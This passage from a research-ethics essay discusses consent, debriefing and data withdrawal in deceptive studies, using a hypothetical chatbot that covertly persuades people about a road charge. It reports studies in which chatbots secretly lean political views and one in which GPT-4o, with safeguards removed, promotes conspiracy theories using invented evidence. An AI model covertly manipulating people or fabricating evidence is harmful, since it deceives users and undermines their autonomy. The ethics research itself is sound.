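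Lasser and colleagues asked students how willing "individuals" would be to participate and how embarrassed or annoyed "participants" were, rather than asking the students about themselves. The wording probably matters. Collins, Kuhn and King found in 1979 that people would volunteer for studies even when they knew exactly what the studies would involve, but were less ready to agree that others would volunteer. Questions about other people may therefore exaggerate the objection rate. They also measure the wrong thing, since a surrogate is an authority only on what he or she would do.

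Asking people "Would you mind?" can produce very different figures from asking "Would you have refused?" Aguinis and Henle report that in a 1982 study by Smith and Berard, only 4 percent of people thought taking part in deceptive research would definitely harm them, but only 65 percent would volunteer for a deceptive study of conformity. The question about refusing bears most directly on the right to decline, and so on whether a board can approve the study. It does not identify people who would have taken part anyway but still resent the lie. Um argues that such people can have a real complaint, because we have a right not to be deceived about our bank balance even if we have no plans to spend the money. A team should ask both questions and report the answers separately.

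Researchers should tell surrogates specifically what the study's worst feature is. In Aguinis and Henle's survey, people's expected willingness was a full point lower when the question mentioned embarrassment than when it mentioned deception. "Some deception" could mean almost anything, and most people will picture something mild. The chatbot team should tell its surrogates that the chatbot has instructions to change their opinion on a political question and will not admit it. If the team is reluctant to say this so bluntly, it probably already suspects that people would object.

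Lasser and colleagues' questionnaire, which follows Fisher and Fyrberg's, has three features that a team should not copy. Students read the experiment's results before judging it, whereas a real participant has to decide without knowing whether the study will find anything. They also rated the importance of the research before considering its effects on anyone, which may have inclined them to approve. The questions about willingness had four answers, from "much less willing" to "much more willing", with no way to say that the information would make no difference.

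People also turn down studies for reasons unrelated to deception, such as lack of time. To account for this, the team can first show surrogates the consent form that real participants would see and ask whether they would sign up. It then reveals the full design to those who said yes and asks whether they would still have agreed. Those who change their minds would have joined the study against their will because of the deception.

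### How many people to ask

Even if nobody in the surrogate sample objects, the true objection rate could be above zero, because the sample may have missed the objectors by chance. If a share *p* of the population would object, the chance that a randomly chosen person would not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* people would is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the objection rate is the value of *p* that makes this last chance 5 percent. If the true rate were higher, a sample of *n* people would include no objectors less than 5 percent of the time.

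When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*pn*). Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n*.

| People asked, none objecting | Upper bound on the objection rate | Objectors among 600 participants at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 60 |
| 60 | 5% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

Most pilots are too small to show that objections are rare. If none of the 30 people in a pilot objects, it could still be true that one in ten of the study's participants would have refused. Even if none of 3,000 surrogates objects, the true rate could be 0.1 percent. At that rate, there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one objector among the chatbot study's 600 participants, and thousands of objectors to an influence that reaches millions of people.

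A single objection raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. With 60 people that is roughly 8 percent, and the team would need about 95 people to bring it back to 5 percent.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the surrogates are a random sample of the people who will take part and that everyone who objects says so. If only half of those who object say so, the bound doubles, and 60 surrogates without a complaint rule out only objection rates above 10 percent. Adding surrogates will not help if the team asks the wrong people or describes the study too favorably. A board should give more weight to the answers of 100 well-chosen people who have read a blunt description than to those of 3,000 students who have read a vague one.

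For the chatbot study, suppose the team shows its consent form to 400 people and 300 say they would sign up. The team then tells these 300 about the hidden aim, and 12 say they would have refused if they had known. The estimated objection rate is 4 percent, with an upper bound a little over 6 percent. The team should therefore expect that about 24 of its 600 participants, and possibly almost 40, would have refused.

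Neither the Common Rule nor the Canadian policy sets an acceptable rate of objection. The board should choose one before it sees the results, since 4 percent will look small to anyone who has already decided to approve the study.

### The person who would have refused

Suppose the board approves the study and one of those 24 people complains at the debriefing. The team tells her that 96 percent of the people it asked would have taken part anyway.

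This reply has some merit. No procedure can guarantee that nobody will mind, and honest studies disappoint people too. Um describes a participant who hates pink and would never have come if she had known the laboratory's walls were pink. The researcher had not mentioned the walls because it seemed obvious nobody would care. Um does not think this was dishonest, since researchers cannot list every fact and have to go by what a reasonable person would want to know. The chatbot team took much more care than that researcher, asking 300 people and listening to their answers. If the board did its job, the participant also faced no more than minimal risk, and the research may teach people something useful about chatbots that try to persuade them. If a single potential objector were enough to stop a study, there would be no deceptive research, including research that almost everyone would have been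 glad to join.

The team, however, hid the chatbot's aim on purpose, whereas the researcher overlooked the walls. For Um this difference is decisive, because the team knowingly took a decision away from the participant on the assumption that she would not care. The researchers asked somebody else, although the decision was hers and she did not need a good reason to refuse, or one that other people share.

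Clarke has a more general objection to what he calls "anticipated consent", in which people with similar preferences decide on a participant's behalf. Autonomy usually means being the author of one's own actions, so another person's agreement could not replace the participant's even if it predicted her preferences perfectly. In practice the prediction will be imperfect, and Clarke notes that people who differ from their group may suffer from a deception in ways their peers do not. For example, someone who has left a manipulative religious sect might find twenty minutes of covert persuasion far more upsetting than the other participants do. The 4 percent may include most of the people the study would seriously hurt, and the percentage does not measure how upset they would be.

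Um and Clarke are right about the individual participant. A low predicted rate of objection is evidence that the board acted carefully, and it can reasonably influence whether a study goes ahead, but it does not give a participant who objects her choice back. The team should at least ask surrogates who object how strongly they feel and why, because a board could reasonably approve a study that would mildly irritate a few people but reject one that would leave the same number feeling violated.

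Authorized deception is better still, because participants are warned that they may be misled, and those who object can decline to take part. Um would make the warning more specific by naming the area in which the researchers may mislead people, as the chatbot team's revised form does. People who accept one kind of deception haven't necessarily accepted others, just as poker players accept bluffing but not cheating with hidden cards.

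Clarke proposes that people rely on advice from someone who knows about the deception. He imagines a trusted relative, Aunt Mabel, who hears the full design from the researchers and advises her niece or nephew whether to take part, without revealing the deception. Clarke calls this indirect consent. Few people have such a relative, so he would like institutions such as ethics committees to take on the role, advising people instead of deciding for them as they do now. He admits that a committee would not know each participant as well as a relative would.

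A surrogate sample could make up for some of that. The chatbot team could state in its consent form that 300 people were willing to take part before they heard the full details, that 12 of them changed their minds afterward, and that most of those 12 did not want researchers involved in their politics. A reader who feels the same way could then decline without learning what the chatbot would do.

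## Debriefing participants and checking that it removes the influence

Suppose the road-charge study goes ahead with the revised consent form. Once a participant has talked to the chatbot and rated the charge, the team owes her an explanation. It has to correct her false beliefs, relieve any distress, justify the deception and let her withdraw her data, which are the four purposes that Sommers and Miller list (quoted in Um).

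A debriefing script shows whether the researchers justified the deception and offered to delete the data, but someone has to measure whether the participant still holds the false belief or still feels bad.

*Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008) adds an apology to debriefing, because deceiving people wrongs them on the face of it, even in a study worth doing. That seems right for the chatbot study, since the team's survey suggests that a few participants would have refused.

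### Timing, detail and format

The APA's Standard 8.07(c), which Oregon State University reproduces, requires psychologists to explain a deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. In a study that runs for a year, the first participants could therefore remain deceived for a year. Researchers have a motive for waiting, because participants who know about the deception can tell people who haven't taken part yet, as Milgram worried they would in New Haven. But participants may act on the false belief until they are debriefed.

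*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that participants in online studies who close the browser window early miss both the full debriefing and the chance to withdraw their data. The chatbot team should arrange beforehand to message anyone who drops out, since those people have still heard part of the chatbot's case.

Northern Illinois University asks its researchers to cover, at a minimum, four things in a debriefing: the real nature of the study, the reasons for the deception, its extent, and the offer to withdraw data. Explaining the extent means telling participants what the researchers led them to believe and what was actually true, not just that some of the information was false.

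An experiment on memory shows the problem with vague debriefings. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed students a video of a theft and then asked them questions containing two errors. One question mentioned a camera, though the thief took a wallet, and another called a woman's grey jacket red. In the second of their two studies, with 439 students, some got no debriefing and some got a typical one, which said that the study had contained misinformation and why. Others got a longer one that explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera as false, but deliberately did not mention the jacket. About a week later, everyone took the memory test again.

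| Of the students who first accepted the error, share who repeated it a week later | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (named in the longer debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Teaching participants how memory fails did almost nothing to correct their beliefs about the jacket, so researchers have to tell them specifically what was false. The road-charge team can't use a single script for this, because the chatbot gave each person different arguments. The team would have to find those arguments in each participant's transcript.

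The students also rated the study more highly, and said they had learned more from it, after the typical debriefing than after none, even though the debriefing had removed neither error. Participants' satisfaction with a debriefing is therefore not evidence that it worked.

Northwestern University expects researchers to submit their debriefing script and to state in their protocol who will debrief people, when and how. Some researchers debrief people in person and others use a page of text. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* describes a session in which the researcher first gently asks what the participant suspected, then gradually reveals the deception. But debriefing people in person is not enough to remove the influence. In Greenspan and Loftus's first study, a research assistant read the typical script aloud to each student. Five days later, 75 percent of those who had accepted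 the jacket error and 63 percent of those who had accepted the camera error repeated it.

Participants may also doubt the debriefing because they have just learned that the researcher lied to them. They may suspect that the researcher is using the explanation to set up another trick. The chatbot team could show people the instructions it gave the chatbot, which are harder to doubt than a summary.

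### Why a belief can outlast its basis

Someone can accept everything in a debriefing and still keep the false belief. The classic demonstration is Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975). Its two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants took a test of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had decided her result at random in advance. Participants told they had done well still thought more highly of their ability at the task than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their false impressions of the participant.

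This was an outcome debriefing, in which researchers say only that the result was false. Ross and colleagues also tried a process debriefing, in which they explained why such impressions tend to survive, and this generally removed the impressions. Hamilton College uses the same term for its gradual, conversational procedure, so someone checking a study that claims to have used a process debriefing should ask what the researchers told people.

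An outcome debriefing can also fail because it leaves out part of the truth. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) describes later work in which McFarland and colleagues told participants that both the test and the score were bogus. This worked better than correcting the score alone. A person who still thinks the test is real has some reason to keep wondering how good she is at it.

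Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for a mechanism. They gave Stanford undergraduates two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of a failed one, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of the students, the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The researchers then revealed that the cases were fictitious. In the second experiment, with 60 students, some had to explain the pattern in writing before they learned this.

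All the students then estimated how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option than failed ones. Without a debriefing, the average estimates of the two halves of the sample were 111 percentage points apart. After a debriefing, they were still 54 points apart, or 74 points if the students had written an explanation. The effect of writing an explanation could be due to chance on this measure alone, but it was clear when the researchers combined all three measures.

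Anderson and colleagues think that people invent reasons for what they see and keep believing those reasons without the evidence. A student who has pictured a brave firefighter running into a burning building can still find the picture convincing after learning that the case was fiction. In the first experiment, students who had given a general reason held on to their beliefs more than those who had only restated the cases. Misunderstanding the debriefing doesn't seem to explain the results, because the students could describe it accurately. One student who had seen the risk-taking version warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody would believe the opposite.

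Some of this perseverance may be reasonable, because an invented case can draw someone's attention to a real cause or remind them of evidence they already had. But the two halves of the sample ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one half was wrong.

A conversation with a chatbot seems likely to produce this kind of perseverance, because people often put its arguments into their own words as they reply. As a possible remedy, Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people after the debriefing to explain why the opposite might be true, but they did not test this. The road-charge team could do this in a few minutes by asking each participant for the best case against the charge.

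### What a standard debriefing leaves behind

Many online studies end with a short, rather vague statement that some of the content was false. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024), Clayton, Porter and colleagues tested whether this is enough to remove the content's influence. They repeated earlier experiments with 1,827 people, using misinformation about COVID-19 and elections. One group read the misinformation, answered questions and then got the debriefing, which is the usual order. Another got the debriefing before the questions. A third read harmless material instead.

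The vaccine misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with the harmless material. Among people who answered after the standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, so about 59 percent of the effect remained.

The misinformation was still having an effect after the debriefing, but we can't be sure that the debriefing had reduced it. The 8.4 points that remained have a standard error of 2.9, which gives a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The difference between the two figures, 5.9 points, was not statistically significant. Its standard error is 3.6, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 13 points, which would be nearly the whole effect.

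The election misinformation had no effect overall, so there was nothing for a debriefing to remove, but among Republicans the debriefing failed on several measures. Standard debriefings worked more reliably on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, which few people feel strongly about.

Clayton and colleagues tried debriefing participants sooner, straight after the questions. This worked for Democrats but not for the sample as a whole. They then combined the early timing with a detailed fact-check and had participants affirm a statement that acknowledged the researchers had shown them false information and corrected the specific claim. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this fuller debriefing made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

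The gain is large, but participants had just clicked to affirm the right answer, and some may have repeated it without believing it. Clayton and colleagues recommend further research on whether the change is sincere and lasting. They also can't say which parts of the debriefing caused it.

Such a statement also needs careful wording, because a debriefing that overstates the truth misleads people a second time. People who had read about the origins of COVID-19 had to affirm that there was no evidence that it "was created in a Chinese lab." Whether the virus escaped from a lab is still disputed, but a participant could easily conclude that this question was settled too.

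### Hurt feelings and false memories

A debriefing can fail even when it is specific, truthful and compulsory. Miketta and Friese had students play Cyberball, an online game of catch in which the other players are really a computer program. Some students got the ball a third of the time, while others got it twice at the start and then never again. The researchers then told the students in writing that the other players and their universities did not exist, that the computer had followed a script, and that chance had decided who was left out. All the students confirmed, as required, that they understood this.

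The debriefing barely helped. Across two studies with a total of 177 students, the positive mood of excluded students was 0.65 standard deviations below that of included students, with or without the debriefing. The gap in negative mood was 0.77 standard deviations without the debriefing and 0.67 with it. In the second study, 52 students answered further questions later, half of them within about 11 hours and some after several days. The excluded students reported more lingering thoughts and bad feelings about the game. These were fairly mild, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the debriefing was meant to resolve them.

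In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) had much more success undoing false memories and beliefs about childhood, though these sound harder to undo. They first tried to convince 123 adults that they had got lost in a shopping centre at age five. A relative, usually the participant's mother, supplied real details about the family's shopping trips. The researchers put the invented story among three true ones and asked about all four in two interviews. By the end, 14 percent of participants said they remembered getting lost, and another 52 percent believed it had happened without remembering it.

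The interviewer then told each participant, over a video call, that one of the four events was false and let them guess which. The interviewer then revealed the answer, said that the research team and not the relative had made up the story, and explained how memories can become distorted. Immediately afterwards, only 6.8 percent of participants still believed the story, as did 8 percent of the 101 who answered a survey three days later. The false memories took longer to fade, with 11 percent still reporting one straight after the debriefing and 6 percent in the later survey. Most people who kept the memory no longer believed it.

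The most likely explanation for the contrast is that people believed they had got lost because someone they trusted had apparently said so, and the debriefing took that reason away. Feeling left out does not depend on a belief in the same way. Miketta and Friese cite earlier research suggesting that Cyberball hurts people even if they know from the start that they are playing with a computer. If knowing the truth beforehand doesn't prevent the hurt, there is little reason to think that learning it afterwards will remove it. Miketta and Friese recommend treating a debriefing as a second manipulation, which has to be at least as strong as the first. For example, researchers could ask excluded students to write about times when other people had liked and included them.

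Debriefing doesn't always remove false memories either. Greene and colleagues describe a study by Oeberst and colleagues in which 56 percent of participants had a false memory after a lot of suggestion from the interviewers. After the researchers explained how such memories arise, 23 percent still had one. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter of participants still remembered the event or accepted that it had happened.

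### Restoration or a second persuasion?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot both to mislead people and to debrief them. In the first of their four studies, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The chatbot argued for the theory with half the participants and against it with the others, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose 13.6 points in the first group and fell 12.1 in the second.

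The people the chatbot had misled then read a notice that it might have used false information, and affirmed that they understood. Next, they talked to a standard version of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and was tasked with rebutting each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. When Costello and colleagues repeated the study with a standard GPT-4o as the persuader, belief rose by 11.9 points after the first conversation, then fell by 15.4 after the debriefing, ending 3.2 points below where it started.

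The corrective conversation lowered belief below its starting level, so it was a second persuasion as well as a correction. Whether that matters depends on the subject. A fact-check classed 91 percent of the participants' theories as false, so most people who ended up more sceptical were better informed than before. But whether a city should charge drivers is partly a matter of values. If the road-charge team used a second chatbot and support for the charge fell below its starting level, the team might only have pushed people the other way.

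Ending below the starting level doesn't prove that the first influence has gone, either. In the first study, people who heard only the chatbot's case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while those it had misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 points below. That gap was about 6 points, even though the corrected group had also heard a rebuttal, and it was nearly 10 points in the repeat with the standard model. The comparison is rough, because the corrective chatbot rebutted particular claims, while the other attacked the whole theory and sometimes made things up. Still, some of the original influence may have remained in the corrected group.

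The misleading conversation also raised people's trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People found the misleading chatbot more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, and rated its arguments as stronger. After the correction, the researchers asked again only about belief in the theory, so the extra trust may have remained. If it did, it could affect what these people later said about the chatbot.

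In another study, the researchers told the misleading chatbot to use only accurate claims. It still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Researchers who check such a conversation only for false claims will find little to correct in the debriefing. The road-charge chatbot may also use only true statements, so the team's debriefing should supply the context the chatbot left out.

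### A check at four points

Researchers rarely report whether a debriefing worked. Miketta and Friese reviewed 39 Cyberball studies published in 2021 and found that 33 either didn't mention a debriefing or gave no details of it. None reported whether it had been effective. Someone checking a past study will therefore often find no evidence either way.

To check that a debriefing removes the influence, a team should measure the belief before the influence, right after it, after the debriefing, and again some weeks later. A control group that is not exposed to the influence should answer the same questions at the same times, because opinions can change on their own and some people hold the belief without being influenced. In Greene and colleagues' study, two of the people who still remembered being lost may really have been lost as children. Without a group that never heard the story, researchers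 can't tell how many adults would have believed something like it anyway.

Call the exposed group's average *E* and the control group's average *C*, and number the four measurements from 0 to 3. The influence still present at measurement *t* is

*D*(*t*) = [*E*(*t*) − *E*(0)] − [*C*(*t*) − *C*(0)].

The share left after the debriefing is *D*(2)/*D*(1), and the share left weeks later is *D*(3)/*D*(1). Clayton and colleagues' vaccine experiment provides the middle two measurements.

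| Measurement | Exposed minus unexposed |
|---|---|
| 0. Before the misinformation | Not measured; about 0 because of random assignment |
| 1. After the misinformation | 14.3 points |
| 2. After the standard debriefing | 8.4 points |
| 3. Weeks later | Not measured |

The debriefing left 59 percent of the effect (8.4/14.3). Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to the whole effect.

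Clayton and colleagues asked different people the question before and after the debriefing. This helps because someone who has just stated a belief may stick to it to seem consistent, which would make the debriefing look less effective than it is. Anderson and colleagues considered this objection to their own results but thought it unlikely, since an earlier study had found perseverance without asking people beforehand. To guard against the problem, a team can randomly choose half of the exposed group to skip the question before the debriefing.

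The team should decide in advance how much leftover influence it would accept, then check whether the results rule out anything larger. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because almost any debriefing would pass that test in a small enough study. Suppose the most the team would accept is 2 points. With a standard error of 2.9, as in the vaccine experiment, even a measured leftover influence of zero would be compatible with a true one of up to 5.7 points. Lowering that upper limit to 2 would take about eight times as many people.

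The last measurement is needed because effects can change after people go home. The false memories of being lost faded mostly in the days after the debriefing, and a correction might also wear off. In the road-charge study, a survey a month later would be much easier to justify once the team has told everyone the truth. Greene and colleagues had a senior researcher, rather than the interviewer, send their follow-up survey so that participants would feel less pressure to please someone they had got to know. They also asked participants whether they had gone along with the interviewer by saying things they suspected were untrue, and 17 percent said they definitely or probably had.

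Besides the belief the researchers set out to change, the questions should cover participants' trust in the source, mood and related opinions. If possible, they should also cover what participants do, such as whether they reverse a purchase.

The team could also add a second control group to test whether the debriefing restores participants' earlier views or persuades them a second time. This group would never talk to the persuasive chatbot but would get the same facts and arguments that the debriefing contains. If the debriefed participants end up with the same views as this group, those facts and arguments can account for any remaining change. If they still favour the charge more than this group does, the chatbot's influence probably remains.

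The team should run this check during the pilot, when it can still rewrite the debriefing. If some influence remains after the debriefing, the team should also go back to the pilot's participants with the improved version, because it promised to explain and remove that influence.

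## Letting participants take back their data

A participant who learns what the road-charge chatbot was doing can't undo the conversation, but she may be able to stop the team from using it. Data withdrawal is a participant's right to have the researchers remove her data from the study after the debriefing. If she objects to the deception, she can use this right to keep her data from the researchers.

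### Who requires it

In Oregon State University's copy of the APA code, Standard 8.07(c) requires psychologists to explain the deception and to "permit participants to withdraw their data." The word "permit" is weak. Read literally, it would let a psychologist comply by being willing to delete data on request, without ever telling participants they could ask. The draft revision of the code would keep the right in almost the same words.

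The APA is stricter about recordings. Under Standard 8.03, psychologists running a deceptive study may record people's voices or images without asking first, but they must get consent at the debriefing before they use the recordings. If participants do nothing, the psychologists can use their answers but not their recordings. A typed conversation with a chatbot falls under the weaker rule for answers, although it may reveal just as much about someone as a recording would.

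In Canada the right covers all research on people, deceptive or not. Under article 3.1 of the Panel on Research Ethics' policy, participants can withdraw their consent at any time without giving a reason and then ask for their data back. Researchers must tell them beforehand about this right and any limits on it.

Unlike the APA's code, the Common Rule does not give participants in deceptive studies a right to withdraw their data. It requires only that they receive additional information afterwards. Participants may stop at any time without penalty, but this doesn't help someone who learns the truth after the session. Many people who run AI studies are computer scientists, whom the APA's code does not bind, so their participants' right to withdraw data may depend entirely on the university.

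Universities word the right differently. *My research requires the use of deception*, from Carleton University in Canada, says researchers must "explicitly offer" withdrawal after revealing the study's true purpose, and participants consent to the use of their data on a separate form. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Debriefing script* also gives participants the choice. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* says a participant who doesn't want researchers to use her data should be able to request its removal, so she has to raise the matter herself. Brigham Young University's *Deception and incomplete disclosure* asks researchers to explain whether participants can withdraw their data, "if applicable", so a researcher could comply by telling them they can't.

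### What withdrawal undoes

If the road-charge team deletes a participant's data, her answers no longer count towards its results and it can't quote from her conversation. But the researchers have still misled her and taken twenty minutes of her time, and she may still hold an opinion that the chatbot gave her.

How much a participant gains by withdrawing her data depends on what she objects to. Someone who would never knowingly help with research on political persuasion gets most of what he wants, because the research goes on without his contribution, but someone who hates being misled gets very little. Radford University tells its researchers that one goal of debriefing is "to repair the breach of informed consent entailed by the deception". Withdrawal probably comes closer to repairing it than an explanation does, but the participant's consent should have covered the experience as well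 as the data, and she can now choose only what happens to the data.

Withdrawing data also doesn't correct a false belief, so the team should finish the correction before it offers to delete anything. People who withdraw will be missing from any later check on whether the debriefing worked. The team can still invite them to answer the follow-up questions, but it can't insist.

### Deadlines, codes and payment

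Withdrawal needs a deadline, because researchers can't take one person's answers out of a published result. The Canadian policy requires them to tell participants about this limit. But if the deadline falls at the end of the debriefing, people have only a minute or two to decide about something they have just learned. The road-charge team could offer withdrawal at the debriefing, offer it again in the survey a month later, and start its final analysis after that. If the chatbot runs on a company's servers, the team should also find out whether the company keeps a copy of the conversations and will delete it.

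Anonymity makes withdrawal harder because researchers can't tell which answers to delete. Canadian researchers who collect data in a way that rules out later withdrawal must justify this to their ethics board and warn participants in advance. The usual compromise is to give each participant a random code, which they can use to withdraw later without giving their name. Researchers can also let participants withdraw before submitting their answers, which requires no code.

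Under the Canadian policy, a participant who withdraws keeps any money already due, and if the study pays a lump sum, she gets all of it. American practice varies. For example, Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on their star sign, their personality and an AI model's analysis of how they had played an investment game. The predictions were actually random. People could withdraw by ticking a box on the debriefing page, but by ticking it they accepted that they "may not be eligible for any bonus payments" from the game.

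The bonus was 10 percent of a participant's pay for every $100,000 in a game that began with $10,000 of play money, so most people probably had little to lose. The warning was still a mistake, because Lee's consent form had promised that people could stop "without adverse consequences". A participant who has just learned that the predictions were fake shouldn't have to work out how much money she would lose by objecting. The warning also makes an empty box unreliable evidence that a participant doesn't object, because she may only want the bonus.

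Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, made it much easier to withdraw. In their study, which was about computer speed rather than AI, participants installed a program that was supposedly testing unspecified "features" but secretly slowed their machines during one of three sets of office tasks. The researchers then explained what they had done and let anyone who objected withdraw silently. They received no data from those who did.

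Withdrawing silently spares people an awkward exchange with a researcher who has just admitted misleading them, but the researchers learn nothing from it. Hastings and colleagues don't report how many people withdrew, and since a withdrawal sends back no data, an objection could look the same as a crashed program. Researchers could easily fix this by having the program send only a signal that someone had withdrawn after the debriefing.

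Researchers also have to decide what happens to the data if a participant does nothing. In Lee's study, people who clicked "Next" without making a choice left their data in. The road-charge team could instead require a choice between two equally prominent buttons, one to keep the data in the study and one to delete them. Above the buttons, the team should promise full payment either way. This would work much like Carleton's form, and the team would not have to guess whether a participant who did nothing had agreed or had stopped reading.

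### Why so few people withdraw

Withdrawals appear to be rare. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot, without telling them it might be instructed to lean left or right. The study was fairly similar to the road-charge one. The chatbots influenced participants. Democrats who discussed a city budget with the conservative chatbot, for example, cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. At the end, the researchers debriefed everyone and let them opt out, and nobody did.

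Nobody withdrew from a smaller study either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Most of them didn't notice the swap. Wu debriefed participants in writing, offered to delete their data and paid them regardless.

Fred Rhodewalt, a psychologist at the University of Utah quoted in *Deceiving subjects*, likewise says that few people withdraw at a debriefing, and that those who withdraw have usually revealed something sensitive, such as a readiness to act aggressively towards another person. He adds that none of his 2,500 to 3,000 participants has complained. He gives no withdrawal figures and was defending a method he uses himself, but his account fits the two AI studies.

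The formula for samples with no objectors puts the true withdrawal rate below about 1 percent when none of 299 people withdraw, and below about 6 percent when none of 50 do. The share who object could be much higher. More than a quarter of the students in Aguinis and Henle's survey thought the deceptive study they read about should not have gone ahead. They were only reading about it, and it was a different kind of study, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

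One reason for the gap is that participants gain almost nothing by withdrawing their data. Someone who resents the deception can reasonably prefer that the researchers use her answers, so that somebody at least learns something from it. Others will consider a few anonymous ratings harmless, whatever they think of the lie.

People may also leave their data in a study because they haven't absorbed the debriefing. Wu showed it before the code participants needed to claim their payment. This is a good way to make sure everyone who finishes sees the debriefing, but it also gives them a reason to hurry past it. What the debriefing discloses matters too. Fisher and colleagues describe telling people about "the potential bias of the AI". A participant told that her chatbot might have been biased has less to object to than one told that it was biased, and in which direction.

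Zero withdrawals should count as only weak evidence that participants accepted the deception, unless the debriefing was specific, withdrawing was easy and free, and the researchers separately asked people whether they minded. A high withdrawal rate would be much stronger evidence that participants objected, though some might withdraw only to delete an embarrassing answer. A team should ask people why they withdrew and make clear that they don't have to answer.

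### People who close the browser

None of this reaches people who close the browser window partway through an online study. In Lee's study, the consent form told people to leave this way. The debriefing came after a final questionnaire of more than 40 items, so anyone who quit during the questionnaire could have left believing that an AI model had predicted how they would invest.

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* measured how often researchers protect participants who leave before the debriefing. From a collection of 770 studies of prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and cooperation, it identified 42 published online studies that had used deception. Only 14 of the 42 reported a debriefing, generally at the end of the task or survey, and none reported a safeguard for people who left early. Just over half of the researchers contacted replied, and all of them confirmed that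 they had not debriefed their dropouts. Several had mentioned data withdrawal in the consent form, but participants did not yet know about the deception when they read it.

The paper argues that such studies violate psychologists' ethics codes, even if the research is valuable and the deception necessary, because dropouts get neither the explanation nor the chance to withdraw their data that the APA requires. Discarding all incomplete responses would solve the problem with the data, but the dropouts would still be deceived.

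Standard 8.07(c) requires psychologists to explain a deception "as early as is feasible", and no later than the end of data collection. A researcher might object that it isn't feasible to explain anything to someone who has gone, but feasibility affects only how soon the explanation comes within that limit. Standard 8.08(b) lets psychologists delay or withhold information at a debriefing only for scientific or humane reasons, and losing touch with someone is neither. The argument therefore still seems right for anyone who leaves after the deception has begun. It doesn't apply to people who leave before that, and a team can separate the two groups by recording the last page each person saw.

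It is also an argument against missing safeguards, so it doesn't rule out online deception altogether. The paper's own preference is for researchers to give up deception, but it goes through several fixes for those who won't:

- **An exit button on every page**, leading to the debriefing. This is cheap, but it fails whenever someone closes the window instead.
- **A script that opens the debriefing when the window closes.** Some browsers block such scripts, so the study has to test for this at the start.
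- **Registration by email.** Each person receives a random code with two links, one to the study and one for withdrawing data later. The researchers store addresses and codes separately, and can send the debriefing to everyone who might have started.
- **A message through the recruitment website**, which can usually reach people by their account number even if it forbids researchers to collect addresses.

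Registration by email is the most thorough option, but it makes people feel less anonymous, and data protection law may not allow it. The road-charge team is recruiting online, so a message through the website is probably its best choice. The message should contain the full debriefing and a withdrawal link. If a dropout doesn't reply, the team should delete her conversation, since someone who closes the window is at least as likely to want it left out as to be willing to let the team use it.

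Dropouts also affect what a low withdrawal rate can show. Suppose that 660 people start the road-charge study, 60 close the window after the chatbot has begun its case, and none of the other 600 withdraws. Nine percent of the people the team misled never said whether they wanted their data withdrawn, and they may well include those who liked the conversation least. The team should report dropouts separately and compare their rates for the two versions of the chatbot. If many more people left the persuasive version, some of them were probably objecting to it.

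### An objection that costs the researcher something

A researcher can record whether participants minded and carry on as before, but a withdrawal removes data from the study. Suppose that 12 of the 300 people who talked to the persuasive chatbot withdraw, and that they had moved 15 points towards the charge while everyone else had moved 5. The measured shift falls from 5.4 points to 5, and the team is not allowed to use the deleted answers to correct for this. It can report how many people withdrew from each group, which at least lets readers judge how far off the result might be.

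Letting participants take back their data gives researchers a reason to avoid deceptions that people will resent, but also a reason to make withdrawal inconvenient or to make the deception sound milder than it was. The board should therefore approve the exact wording of the withdrawal form along with the debriefing script.

The penalty is also small at the withdrawal rates researchers usually see. A team that loses 12 people can recruit and mislead 12 more. To make withdrawals matter more, the board could set a limit in advance, based on the objection rate it was willing to accept when it approved the study. If withdrawals passed that limit, the team would have to stop recruiting and return to the board.

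## What participants' later approval shows

The withdrawal rate is a poor guide to what participants think of a deception, so some researchers have asked them directly. Most participants say they approve, even after some very unpleasant experiments.

### How many say they were glad

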